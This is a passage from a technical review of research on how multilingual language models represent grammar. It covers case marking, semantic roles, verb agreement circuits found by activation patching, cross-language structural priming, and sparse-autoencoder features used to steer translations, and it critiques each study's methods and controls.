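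Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *TurBLiMP* by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. Their benchmark covers 16 grammatical phenomena, and some of its sentence pairs differ in whether the object has the right case ending. The Turkish verb for "trust," for instance, takes a dative object, so *zevkine güvenirim* "I trust her taste" is correct and the accusative *zevkini güvenirim* is not. They put such pairs into all six orders of subject, verb and object. The table shows how strongly native speakers and two models preferred the correct sentence. BERTurk is a small encoder trained only on Turkish, and EuroLLM is a multilingual decoder with 9 billion parameters. Speakers' preferences are differences in standardized ratings and the models' are differences in log probability, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

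| Order | Speakers | BERTurk | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 1.98 | 13.41 | 5.24 |
| SVO | 1.92 | 10.24 | 3.40 |
| OSV | 1.81 | 11.92 | 2.77 |
| OVS | 1.70 | 13.44 | 4.39 |
| VSO | 1.68 | 7.87 | 2.42 |
| VOS | 1.75 | 10.16 | 2.83 |

On average, both models preferred the correct ending in every word order, so their knowledge of Turkish case is not limited to the usual SOV order. But the strength of that preference varied with order. EuroLLM's preference was about half as strong in OSV and VSO sentences as in SOV ones, while speakers' preferences weakened by 15 percent at most. BERTurk's preference was 41 percent weaker in VSO than in SOV, although Başar and colleagues describe the model as robust on these sentences. BERTurk may also have had an advantage, because it suggested many of the words in the test sentences.

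To pass, a model has to match a verb with the ending it requires. This tests grammatical role more directly than restoring a hidden word does, but a model could pass by learning that "trust" goes with a dative noun somewhere in the sentence, without representing that noun as the object.

### Who did what to whom

In a passive sentence such as "The author was saved by the lawyer," the subject is the patient, the one acted on, and the lawyer is the agent, the one who acts. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether models represent agents and patients when word meaning gives no hint. Starting from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author," they compared each with two others:

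- "The author was saved by the lawyer," which has the same agent and patient but a different construction.
- "The author saved the lawyer," which has the same construction but reverses the agent and patient.

In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the activations for the original sentence were more similar to those for the reversed sentence than to those for the passive. People rated the passive as more similar to the original than the reversed sentence was. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than agent and patient roles do.

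The order of the nouns can't explain this, since both alternatives put the author first and the lawyer last. But only the passive contains "was" and "by," so the models' similarity scores may partly reflect shared words and sentence length. Roles could also take up a small part of the representation and so have little effect on similarity measured across all of a layer's activations.

Denning and colleagues looked for such a part in a second experiment. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." They trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and recipient or reversed them. The training data covered ten constructions and the test data covered the other two, so no trick specific to one construction would work. Most classifiers that used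 a layer's activations scored below 60 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best, on GPT-2's fifth layer, averaged about 63 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which constructions were held out.

Attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others when a layer updates it, gave much better results. A classifier for one head in BERT's eleventh layer reached 79 percent using only the attention weights between the main words of a sentence, and its accuracy hardly changed when the two sentences differed more in construction. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient across most constructions, active and passive. It was the best of 144 heads, so its score may be slightly inflated, but several others also did well. Denning and colleagues analyzed attention only in BERT, because in the other models a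 word can't attend to the words after it. They also didn't disable the head to see whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

Tests on ordinary text have found clearer evidence of semantic roles in the activations. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small English models, froze their transformer layers, and trained a simple readout to find the answer to questions like "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. It scored 12 to 19 points higher on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, than the same readout on untrained layers. However, many such questions are easy because the answer to "who" is a person and the sentence may mention only one. Denning and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing participants who could fill either role equally well.

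The weak results of Denning and colleagues are compatible with the success of the probes on swapped English nouns, because the two experiments used activations at different tokens. Papadimitriou and colleagues probed the activation at each noun to test whether that noun was a subject. Denning and colleagues probed a single token that stands for the whole sentence, in most models the final period, to test whether two sentences had the same participants in the same roles. If a model has already marked "author" as the subject at the word "author", repeating this at the period would do little to help it predict what comes next. Attention heads can still get the information from the activations at the nouns.

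The English and Greek results also suggest a possible sequence, in which a model works out roles from word order in its middle layers and then needs the order less. Nobody has shown that this happens. The English study could not vary order without changing roles, and the Greek study did not test roles. A single experiment could do both in a language with case marking, by probing the same noun in four versions of one sentence. In Turkish, for example:

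| Sentence | Meaning | Position of Fatma | Role of Fatma |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fatma Ahmet-i gör-dü* | "Fatma saw Ahmet" | first | subject |
| *Ahmet-i Fatma gör-dü* | "Fatma saw Ahmet" | second | subject |
| *Fatma-yı Ahmet gör-dü* | "Ahmet saw Fatma" | first | object |
| *Ahmet Fatma-yı gör-dü* | "Ahmet saw Fatma" | second | object |

If a probe trained on English correctly identifies Fatma's role in all four sentences, it can't be relying on position or a memorized case ending. Running the probe at every layer would also show whether role becomes decodable as word order becomes less so. In a decoder, the probe would have to be applied to a token after the verb.

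## Verb agreement in languages that mark it and languages that do not

A probe can find the subject of a verb in a model's activations whether or not the model uses that information. Verb agreement allows a test of use, because a model needs the subject's person and number to choose between *speak* and *speaks*. Languages also differ in how often they require this choice, as the present tense of "speak" shows:

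| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
| you (singular) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he or she | speaks | habla | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

If the same parts of a model handle verb agreement in Spanish and Finnish but have no such role in Swedish, they can't depend on Spanish endings, and their role probably has to do with agreement.

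### How well models handle agreement

In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues measured how often models get agreement right in 101 languages. They took sentences from annotated corpora and made a copy of each with the verb in the wrong form ("The boys walks"), which gave them 128,321 pairs. They then checked whether a model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The two best of the 42 models they tested, versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, both averaged 90.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both scored about 98 percent on the languages most common on the web and about 80 percent on the least common ones.

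A verb can be correct without matching its subject. In the Turkish corpora, only 16 percent of plural nouns that came before their verb had a plural verb, so a model that favors the singular there follows normal usage. Jumelet and colleagues left out such cases by checking how consistently each language's verbs matched their subjects.

The models' scores also depended on surface features. The models preferred the correct sentence less strongly when there was an attractor, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet," and when the correct verb form had more tokens than the wrong one. High scores in both Spanish and Finnish don't show whether a model uses the same mechanism for both, since the benchmark tests only the model's output.

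### Shared neurons and a shared direction

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for shared mechanisms by changing one neuron at a time. After "The doctor near the cars," a model should prefer *observes* to *observe*. Let

*y* = P(wrong verb form) / P(correct verb form).

They gave one neuron the value it has for "The doctors near the cars," left the others alone, and calculated

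effect = (*y* after − *y* before) / *y* before.

The effect is 1 if the wrong form goes from a tenth as likely as the correct one to a fifth as likely. For each language and construction, the researchers listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects.

The English and French lists overlapped significantly for every construction in XGLM, a multilingual decoder with 564 million parameters, but rarely in mBERT. Even in XGLM, most of the listed neurons were specific to one language. The English agreement neurons had almost no overlap with the neurons that mattered for common word pairs such as "police officer," so they were not simply responding to words that often occur together. Mueller and colleagues also found two distinct sets of agreement neurons, one for verbs right next to their subject and one for verbs separated from it.

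Overlap between lists like these can exaggerate how much two languages share. De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, point out that similar processes tend to occur in the same layers. Two random lists of 30 neurons drawn from all 9,984 in mBERT would share 0.09 neurons on average, but two drawn from a single layer of 768 would share 1.2. The lists for two languages could therefore overlap 13 times more than expected by chance across the whole model, just because the model handles agreement in the same layer for both.

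To avoid this, de Varda and Marelli compared lists of 100 neurons from a single layer, where two lists would share 13 neurons by chance. They selected neurons that predicted whether a verb was correct, but did not intervene on them. In mBERT, two languages shared about 25 neurons on average when the subject and verb were adjacent and 28 when they were far apart. In XLM-RoBERTa, the figures were about 29 and 43. The languages therefore share more neurons than their use of the same layers would explain, at least among the five studied.

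Using a signal found in one language to change the output in another is better evidence of shared structure than overlapping lists. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) did this with Gemma 2B, a decoder, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. They found that one attention head in layer 13 carried the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The head's output differed between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the output's values.

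They calculated this direction from English sentences, then added a multiple of it to the head's output for Spanish sentences with singular subjects. This made the model switch to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction made it switch from plural to singular. Most other predictions stayed the same. In one example, *es* "is" and *era* "was" were replaced by *son* "are" and *eran* "were" among the ten most likely next words, while common words such as *de* and *en* remained. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the intervention weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

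The signal can't be specific to English verb forms, since *are* and *son* don't share an ending. It could still depend on a surface cue in the noun, because English and Spanish both form most plurals with *-s*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used only single-token nouns, so the model never received the *-s* as a separate token, but models can also learn about the spelling of whole tokens. Italian would be a better test, because plurals such as *libri* "books" don't end in *-s*.

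Other methods have located number signals that affect the verb. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) transferred agreement mechanisms between languages. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) changed English verbs by editing features from sparse autoencoders.

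### Patching one attention head

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared many more languages, 29 in total. Of these, 24 have verb agreement and four (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) do not, at least in the forms tested. English is in between because only the third person singular has its own ending. The six models came from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and had 3 to 9 billion parameters.

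Gidi and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their prompts read "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he," translated into each language, and the model had to supply the verb. For "I speak" and "he speaks," the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt ending in "he" and save the output of every attention head. This is the clean run.
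2. Run it on the same prompt ending in "I," where it should prefer *speak*. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the output of one head with its saved output from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves toward *speaks*.
5. Do the same for every other head, for 50 verbs, and with the roles of "he" and "I" exchanged.

If patching a head moves the model toward *speaks*, that head carries information that distinguishes "he" from "I" and affects the choice of verb.

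The measurements use logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. **Target-logit recovery** is the rise in the score of the clean run's correct form, averaged over verbs:

*M*<sub>target</sub> = mean of (patched score of *speaks* − corrupted score of *speaks*).

**Minimal-pair recovery** compares the two forms. Let Δ be the score of *speaks* minus the score of *speak*, averaged over verbs. Then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

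*M*<sub>pair</sub> = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (Δ<sub>clean</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>).

A value of 0 means patching the head did not change the preference between the forms, and 1 means it restored the clean run's full preference. The invented scores below show how the two measures can differ.

| Run | *speaks* | *speak* | Δ | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
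|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("he") | 12 | 8 | 4 | | |
| Corrupted ("I") | 7 | 11 | −4 | | |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 9 | 11 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 9 | 13 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

Head B makes every form of "speak" more likely, which has nothing to do with agreement, but its target-logit recovery is as high as head A's. Minimal-pair recovery is therefore the better measure of agreement, but it can't be used for Swedish, where both pronouns take *talar* and there is no second form to compare. Comparisons with such languages have to use target-logit recovery.

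For each language, Gidi and colleagues arranged the results in a map with one number per head. To compare two languages in the same model, they took the absolute value of each number and calculated the Pearson correlation between the maps. A high correlation means the same heads matter in both languages, even if a head promotes the correct form in one and suppresses it in the other.

### Similarity between languages

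Among languages with agreement, the correlation between minimal-pair maps averaged 0.59. It was positive for every pair of pronouns, in both patching directions.

| Pronouns | Mean correlation, each direction | Does the English verb change? |
|---|---|---|
| I / you | 0.69, 0.63 | no |
| I / he | 0.60, 0.64 | yes |
| we / they | 0.52, 0.50 | no |
| he / they | 0.54, 0.56 | yes |

Individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery. Even so, maps were much more similar between two languages with agreement than between one with agreement and one without.

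A correlation of 0.59 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the maps of unrelated tasks would be. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide this baseline for a small BLOOM model by counting how often each head was active when the model completed sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to." The counts for English and Chinese correlated at 0.72, but the counts for this task and an unrelated English task still correlated at 0.48, so some heads are apparently active in almost any task. The numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Gidi and colleagues, who measured the effect of patching rather than activity. Still, a positive correlation clearly doesn't have to come from shared grammar. The layer problem that de Varda and Marelli describe also applies here, because the maps cover all layers at once.

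The lower similarity between languages with and without agreement is better evidence, but three of the four languages without it (Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) are closely related, so the comparison depends mostly on Scandinavian and Chinese. Testing Icelandic could help because it is related to the Scandinavian languages but has agreement. If its maps resembled those for Turkish more than those for Swedish, ancestry could not explain the resemblance.

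### English with and without agreement

English became more similar to the languages that mark agreement when the English verb had to change. This happened in all six models, most strongly in Gemma and BLOOM and only slightly in Mistral and Llama 2.

This is the study's most valuable result. As with Georgian case marking, the comparison stays within one language, so vocabulary, script and training text stay the same while the need for verb agreement varies. Gidi and colleagues conclude that shared grammatical operations, rather than the identity of the language, determine how much machinery a model shares.

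The English contrasts in which the verb changes also use different pronoun pairs from those in which it does not. The verb changes between "I" and "he" and between "he" and "they," but not between "I" and "you" or "we" and "they." The table above suggests that this difference in pronouns does not by itself make the maps for the first two contrasts more similar. Among languages with agreement, the average correlation is 0.586 both for the contrasts in which the English verb changes and for those in which it does not. This check is imperfect because it uses minimal-pair recovery, while the English comparison uses target-logit recovery.

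Noise is a more serious problem. After "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense," the correct form for both "I" and "you" is already in the prompt, so a model can copy it and ignore the pronoun. Zhang and colleagues found separate heads for copying and inflection in a small Qwen model. A copying head was active in both English and Chinese when the model continued sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also," but a head that promoted past-tense forms was frequently active only in English. If a model mostly copies *speak*, replacing "I" with "you" should barely affect the verb's score, and any small effects that remain may vary from verb to verb. A map of such effects would be mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

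The size of this effect depends on each map's reliability, which is how well it correlates with another map of the same language made from different verbs. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of map 1 × reliability of map 2).

In this invented example, English and Spanish share their heads to the same degree for both contrasts:

| English contrast | True correlation | Reliability, Spanish | Reliability, English | Observed correlation |
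|---|---|---|---|---|
| I / he | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| I / you | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

English appears to move toward Spanish when its verb changes, but only the quality of the measurement has improved.

The appendices do not rule this out. They show that neither model size nor accuracy on the task fully explains the similarities, and that instruction tuning makes little difference. But they do not report the size of the patching effects or the reliability of the maps. In BLOOM, similarity between languages tended to increase during training, which could mean that shared heads developed gradually or that the maps became less noisy as the model improved.

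The maps for the four languages without agreement had fairly low similarity to one another, which suggests that they contain little signal. Three of the six pairs are Scandinavian languages with very similar grammar and vocabulary. If the maps reflected a real mechanism, one would expect a model to share it between Swedish and Norwegian. Gidi and colleagues instead take the low similarity as proof that the measure does not simply pick up a universal baseline.

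Even if noise explained the whole difference, the English result would still show that when English needs agreement, some of the heads involved are the same ones that matter in Spanish or Finnish. But it would not be evidence that the model uses a different mechanism when no agreement is needed, because a noisy map can't reveal which heads the model is using.

Splitting the 50 verbs into two halves and correlating the maps from each half would measure reliability directly. A second control would be a different task with a strong effect, such as replacing "present tense" with "past tense" in the prompt. If the English map for "I" and "he" resembled the Spanish map for the same pronouns more than the Spanish map for tense, a lack of signal could not explain the difference.

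### Attention to the pronoun

For each language, Gidi and colleagues also took the 20 heads with the largest effects and measured how much of the heads' attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt when the model predicted the last token of the verb.

| Languages | Measure used to choose heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With agreement | minimal-pair | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
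| With agreement | target-logit | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Without agreement | target-logit | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The heads chosen in languages with agreement attended more to the pronoun, as expected if they carry its person and number to the verb. Noise could also produce part of this difference. If the maps for Swedish and Chinese contain little signal, many of their top 20 heads will be unrelated to pronouns.

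When the same head was in the top 20 for two languages with agreement, it divided its attention in nearly the same way in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that shared heads have similar functions. But each division consists of three shares that add up to 1, and the largest nearly always goes to the rest of the prompt, so most divisions will look alike. In the table, the average profiles of languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the study treats them as clearly different. That figure is not a fair baseline for 0.93, because averages vary less than individual heads. A better baseline would be the similarity across languages of heads that have no effect on agreement, since a head may divide its attention in much the same way in every language, whatever its function.

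Similar attention would also not show how the model turns the pronoun's features into the right ending. Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, but each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that neurons in these parts respond to the number signal and promote matching verbs. One neuron in layer 17 promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. A model may therefore use the same step across languages to carry number to the verb, but partly separate neurons to choose the verb's form.

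### Conjugation tables and ordinary sentences

Patching requires the clean and corrupted prompts to line up token by token, so Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. This includes the Spanish *meto* and *metes* ("I put," "you put"), which the model splits into *met-o* and *met-es*, but excludes *conozco* and *conoces* ("I know," "you know"), which it splits into *con-oz-co* and *con-oces*. They also dropped every prompt on which the model gave the wrong form. Their results therefore cover only correct agreement in verbs that meet this token requirement, and the shared heads may matter less for irregular verbs or for languages that the model handles poorly.

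The prompts resemble lines from a grammar book more than ordinary sentences, and Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may differ in natural text. The subject is also always a pronoun just before the verb, so in all 29 languages a head that attends to the nearest pronoun would do as well as one that identifies the subject. Comparing languages can't expose this surface cue, because the prompt has the same layout in each of them. Mueller and colleagues found that adjacent and separated subjects involve different neurons, so the heads that matter in these prompts may not be the ones that handle longer sentences.

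Ferrando and Costa-jussà made position a less useful cue by using subjects followed by a relative clause, but they did this only in English and Spanish. A test in more languages could use sentences like "The friend of the teachers speaks," in which the noun nearest the verb has the wrong number. Changing "friend" to "friends" should change the verb, while changing "teachers" to "teacher" should not. If patching the shared heads transferred the first change but not the second in languages as different as Spanish, Finnish and Turkish, those heads would be carrying the subject's number and not just the nearest noun's. The Turkish sentences would have to contrast persons (such as "I" and "you") because a singular verb is also correct with a plural subject.

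## Priming and steering grammar from one language to another

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a number signal found in English sentences to change Spanish verbs. Researchers have used two other methods to look for this kind of influence in more languages and constructions. In structural priming, they put a sentence in one language before a sentence in another, without changing the model's activations. In steering, they change the activations directly, often using features found with a sparse autoencoder.

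### How to measure priming

People tend to reuse a construction they have just heard. After hearing "the referee was punched by one of the fans," they are more likely to use a passive to describe an unrelated event. Bilingual people also do this across languages, which many psychologists take as evidence that their two languages share some grammar.

English and Dutch each have two ways to describe giving or showing something to someone:

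| Construction | Dutch prime | English target |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional | *De kok toont een hoed aan de bokser*, "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" | "The cowboy gives an apple to the pirate" |
| Double object | *De kok toont de bokser een hoed*, "The cook shows the boxer a hat" | "The cowboy gives the pirate an apple" |

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, give a model one of the primes and calculate the probability of each target. They then work out the prepositional target's share of the total:

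share = P(prepositional target | prime) / [P(prepositional target | prime) + P(double-object target | prime)].

Suppose a model gives the prepositional and double-object targets probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 after the prepositional prime, and 0.03 and 0.02 after the double-object prime. The prepositional target's share of the combined probability is then 0.80 after the first prime and 0.60 after the second, so the priming effect is 0.20. The model favors the prepositional target after both primes, but taking the difference cancels out that general preference.

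Both primes describe the same event with the same nouns and verb, so their topic and content words can't favor either target. In a test entirely in English, the word "to" could favor the prepositional target, because it also occurs in the prepositional prime and language models tend to repeat recent words. The Dutch prime avoids this overlap because it has *aan* instead.

The PolyLM models were not trained on Greek, yet a Greek passive made another Greek passive more likely. This is probably because every Greek passive in the test contained *apo* ("by"), which a model can repeat without knowing the language. The models showed no priming in either direction between Greek and English, where there was no such word to repeat.

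### Eight human experiments repeated on models

Michaelov and colleagues repeated eight cross-language experiments that psychologists had run on bilinguals, covering English and five other languages. They also reversed the direction of four experiments for which no human results existed. They tested five XGLM and two PolyLM models, with 564 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the number of models that showed significant priming. "Genitive" refers to the choice between "the nun's egg" and "the egg of the nun."

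| Language and construction | Into English (of 7 models) | Out of English (of 7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, giving and showing | 6 | 7 |
| Dutch, genitive | 7 | 7 |
| Spanish, active or passive | 4 | 6 |
| Greek, active or passive | 5 | 2 |
| Polish, active or passive | 4 | 1 |
| German, giving and showing | 1 | 2 |

Priming was reliable for Dutch and fairly common for Spanish in both directions. For Greek and Polish, it occurred mostly when English was the target language. The weak German results may reflect the language itself, since German uses the prepositional construction more restrictively and the effect in people was also small.

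Four of the XGLM models were not meant to be trained on Dutch or Polish, but Michaelov and colleagues estimate that their training text contained between 1.8 and 152.5 million tokens of Dutch, which was probably enough for priming. *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models* (2023), by the same researchers, found that priming emerged in a Dutch–English model with fewer than a million tokens of the second language.

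### Bilingual models trained from scratch

XGLM was trained on less Greek and Polish text than Spanish, so the weak effects for those two languages could be due to the smaller amount of data. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, removed this difference by training 16 small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. They trained each model on only its first language for the first half of training, then on either a mixture of both languages or only the second.

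Psychologists have usually found stronger priming from a person's first language into their second than in the other direction. But the second language in most of those experiments was English, so the difference could be due to either the order of learning or English itself. Arnett and colleagues trained models in both orders and found stronger priming into English whether the models learned it first or second.

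They suggest that the reason is word order, which matters more in English than in Polish or Greek, where case endings show the roles. Their results only partly fit this. In the models trained on a mixture, priming into English was significant for all five sets of test sentences. Priming out of English was significant for Dutch sentences about giving and showing and for Greek passives, but not for Spanish passives. If fixed word order in the target language explained the results, priming should have been stronger into Spanish than into Greek. Stray English in the other languages' training text may also have strengthened priming into English.

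Priming appeared only after training on the second language began. In the English–Dutch model, it became stable about 600 training steps after Dutch was introduced, when the model had read 4.9 million Dutch tokens. Models that switched completely to their second language became much worse at predicting the first. Of these models, all the Dutch and Spanish ones still showed some priming at the end, but most of the Polish and Greek ones did not.

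The Dutch result holds under other training conditions. *Beetle* (Salhan, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) trained Dutch–English models on two text collections with five schedules, in which English made up 10 to 50 percent of the total. Dutch genitives primed English ones significantly in nine of the ten models, and the effect narrowly missed significance in the tenth (p = 0.051). English was always the second language, so these models can't help explain why priming differs between directions.

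### Priming through meaning

Priming across languages avoids repeating words, but the prime can still contain translations of words in the target. Dutch *aan* can make "to" more likely because the two words often correspond, and *van* can do the same for "of." This problem affects every experiment in the table, because one construction in each pair contains a preposition with a close English equivalent. A model that had learned which prepositions correspond might therefore show priming without any shared representation of the constructions.

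Using *por* in an active sentence would test this. The Spanish passive *El camión es perseguido por el taxi*, "The truck is chased by the taxi," contains *por*, but so does the active *El taxi pasa por el parque*, "The taxi goes through the park." If both sentences made English passives equally likely, *por* would be enough to explain the effect.

Priming could also carry over the order of participants. In Greek, *O kleftis klotsiete apo ton athliti* means "The thief is kicked by the athlete." Greek can also put the thief first in an active sentence, *Ton klefti klotsaei o athlitis*, because the accusative *ton klefti* still marks him as the one kicked. A model that represents the passive itself, not just the order of participants, should favor an English passive after the first sentence but not the second.

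Michaelov and colleagues raise a different possibility. Similar sentences tend to occur close together in text, so a model may have learned that one passive often follows another. If some of its training text switched between languages, the model could have learned the same association between separate Dutch and English representations.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) filtered out most such text before training models on English and one of 15 other languages. They then put a translation of a correct English sentence before both that sentence and an incorrect version of it. The translations affected which version the models preferred, and the effect was again stronger into English than out of it. But when the preceding sentence had the same type of grammar and entirely different words, it was little better than an unrelated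 sentence. Issam and colleagues conclude that structure without shared meaning is not enough for reliable transfer.

That doesn't refute the earlier priming results, because the two tests measure different things. "The boys walk" and the incorrect "The boys walks" have the same construction, so a prime with that construction supports both about equally. Structural priming can affect a choice between an active and a passive, which are different constructions. Testing the filtered models on that choice would show whether priming survives without mixed-language text.

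### How sparse autoencoders split activations

Priming experiments show that a prime changes a model's output, but not which activations cause the change. Looking at single neurons often doesn't help, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It approximates an activation *x* as

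*x* = *b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) *v*<sub>*i*</sub> + error.

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of all feature activations).

The first term keeps the combination close to the original activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The autoencoder is trained without labels for plurals, so researchers have to discover afterwards whether any of its features responds to them.

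In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions, or 32,768 features for Llama.

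### Finding shared features

For each language and grammatical category, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the category in a sentence, for example a past-tense verb or an accusative noun. They then estimated how much each feature affected the probe's answer:

effect ≈ (change in the probe's score per unit of the feature) × (change in the feature between two inputs).

This approximation avoids running the model separately for every feature. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists between languages, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap reached 50 percent for some categories, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of 32 features. One feature was influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For number, tense, gender and case, most features were influential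 in only a few languages, though a few were influential in many.

These lists are more informative than the neuron lists for mBERT, because a feature is more likely than a neuron to have a single meaning. But each probe's input was the sum of the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, which is unusual. Longer sentences have larger sums and are also more likely to contain a plural or a past-tense verb, in any language, so some shared features might reflect sentence length. If length were the main reason features were shared, the lists for different categories should also overlap heavily, but they overlapped by only 14 percent on average. The lists for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 41 percent, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words that mark both, such as the French *il* "he."

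The autoencoders may also exaggerate how much languages share, since Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent features specific to other languages poorly or lose them. A probe for Turkish would then have to rely on features learned from English. The Llama autoencoder did recover most of the model's predictive performance (93 percent in English, 85 percent in Turkish and 81 percent in Chinese), but the missing part could still include features specific to Turkish or Chinese. The similar overlap in Llama and Aya is also less surprising because both autoencoders learned from the same mostly English text. Training new autoencoders on equal amounts of text in each language would show how much of the overlap remains.

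### Removing features and steering translations

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter ranked most multilingual lowered it to 64 percent. Removing features that mattered in just one language had much less effect.

This doesn't show that Llama itself depends on the shared features. The researchers had chosen them for their influence on these same probes, so removing them was bound to hurt the probes' performance. The ranking also reflected both the strength of each feature's effect and the number of languages that share it, which makes the result for the top quarter less surprising. A fairer comparison would remove equally influential features that differ only in how many languages share them.

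The translation experiment does test the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues asked the models to translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. While a model wrote the translation, they set one feature to a multiple of the highest value they had recorded for it. They used one feature for each grammatical category and left out gender in Turkish, which has none. They then used the probes to check whether the translation had changed, for instance from present to past tense.

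Changing one feature was often enough, though not for every category, and the outputs of probes for other categories rarely changed. Extreme values can make a model produce nonsense, which might also flip a probe, but nonsense would probably have affected several probes at once. The method did sometimes produce nonsense, and the researchers had to adjust its strength for each category and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The researchers tested case only in the comparison of feature lists, so there is no evidence that changing a shared case feature would change a noun's ending.

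Turning up a feature can change a model's output even if the feature doesn't play that role in normal use. In a small English model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they turned it up after phrases like "The man that the dog bites." In normal use, however, the feature followed the grammatical number of "dog" rather than "man," which is the subject of the next verb. They recommend checking that a feature normally takes clearly different values in the sentences where it is supposed to matter. For translation, this would mean checking that a plural feature is already active in unaltered plural sentences in each language and inactive in matching singular ones.

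### Endings, meanings and missing categories

A plural feature may depend on the ending *-s*, like the number signal that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found. Researchers can test this with words that are plural without *-s*, such as "children" and the German *Kinder*, and with singular words that end in *-s*, such as "bus." The Turkish plural ending is *-ler* or *-lar*, so a single feature that makes the model write plurals in both French and Turkish can't simply be an instruction to add *-s*.

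The feature could still represent something narrower than number. One feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov examined seemed to mark only plurals that refer to people, such as "children." Test sentences about parents, doctors and actors would not reveal the difference, so the test set should also include plural objects and animals.

Gender needs a different control, because a shared "masculine" feature might respond to men and boys instead of grammatical gender. The moon has no sex, but the word for it is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*). A feature for grammatical gender should therefore respond differently to the two words, while a feature for male people should respond to neither.

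Languages that lack a grammatical category can serve as a negative control. The Turkish pronoun *o* means "he," "she" or "it," so it doesn't mark gender. If the masculine feature is active at *o* in a sentence about a man named Hasan, it must be tracking information about Hasan, because Turkish has no grammatical gender. Such a feature could still help produce "he" in an English translation, but it would not represent grammatical gender.

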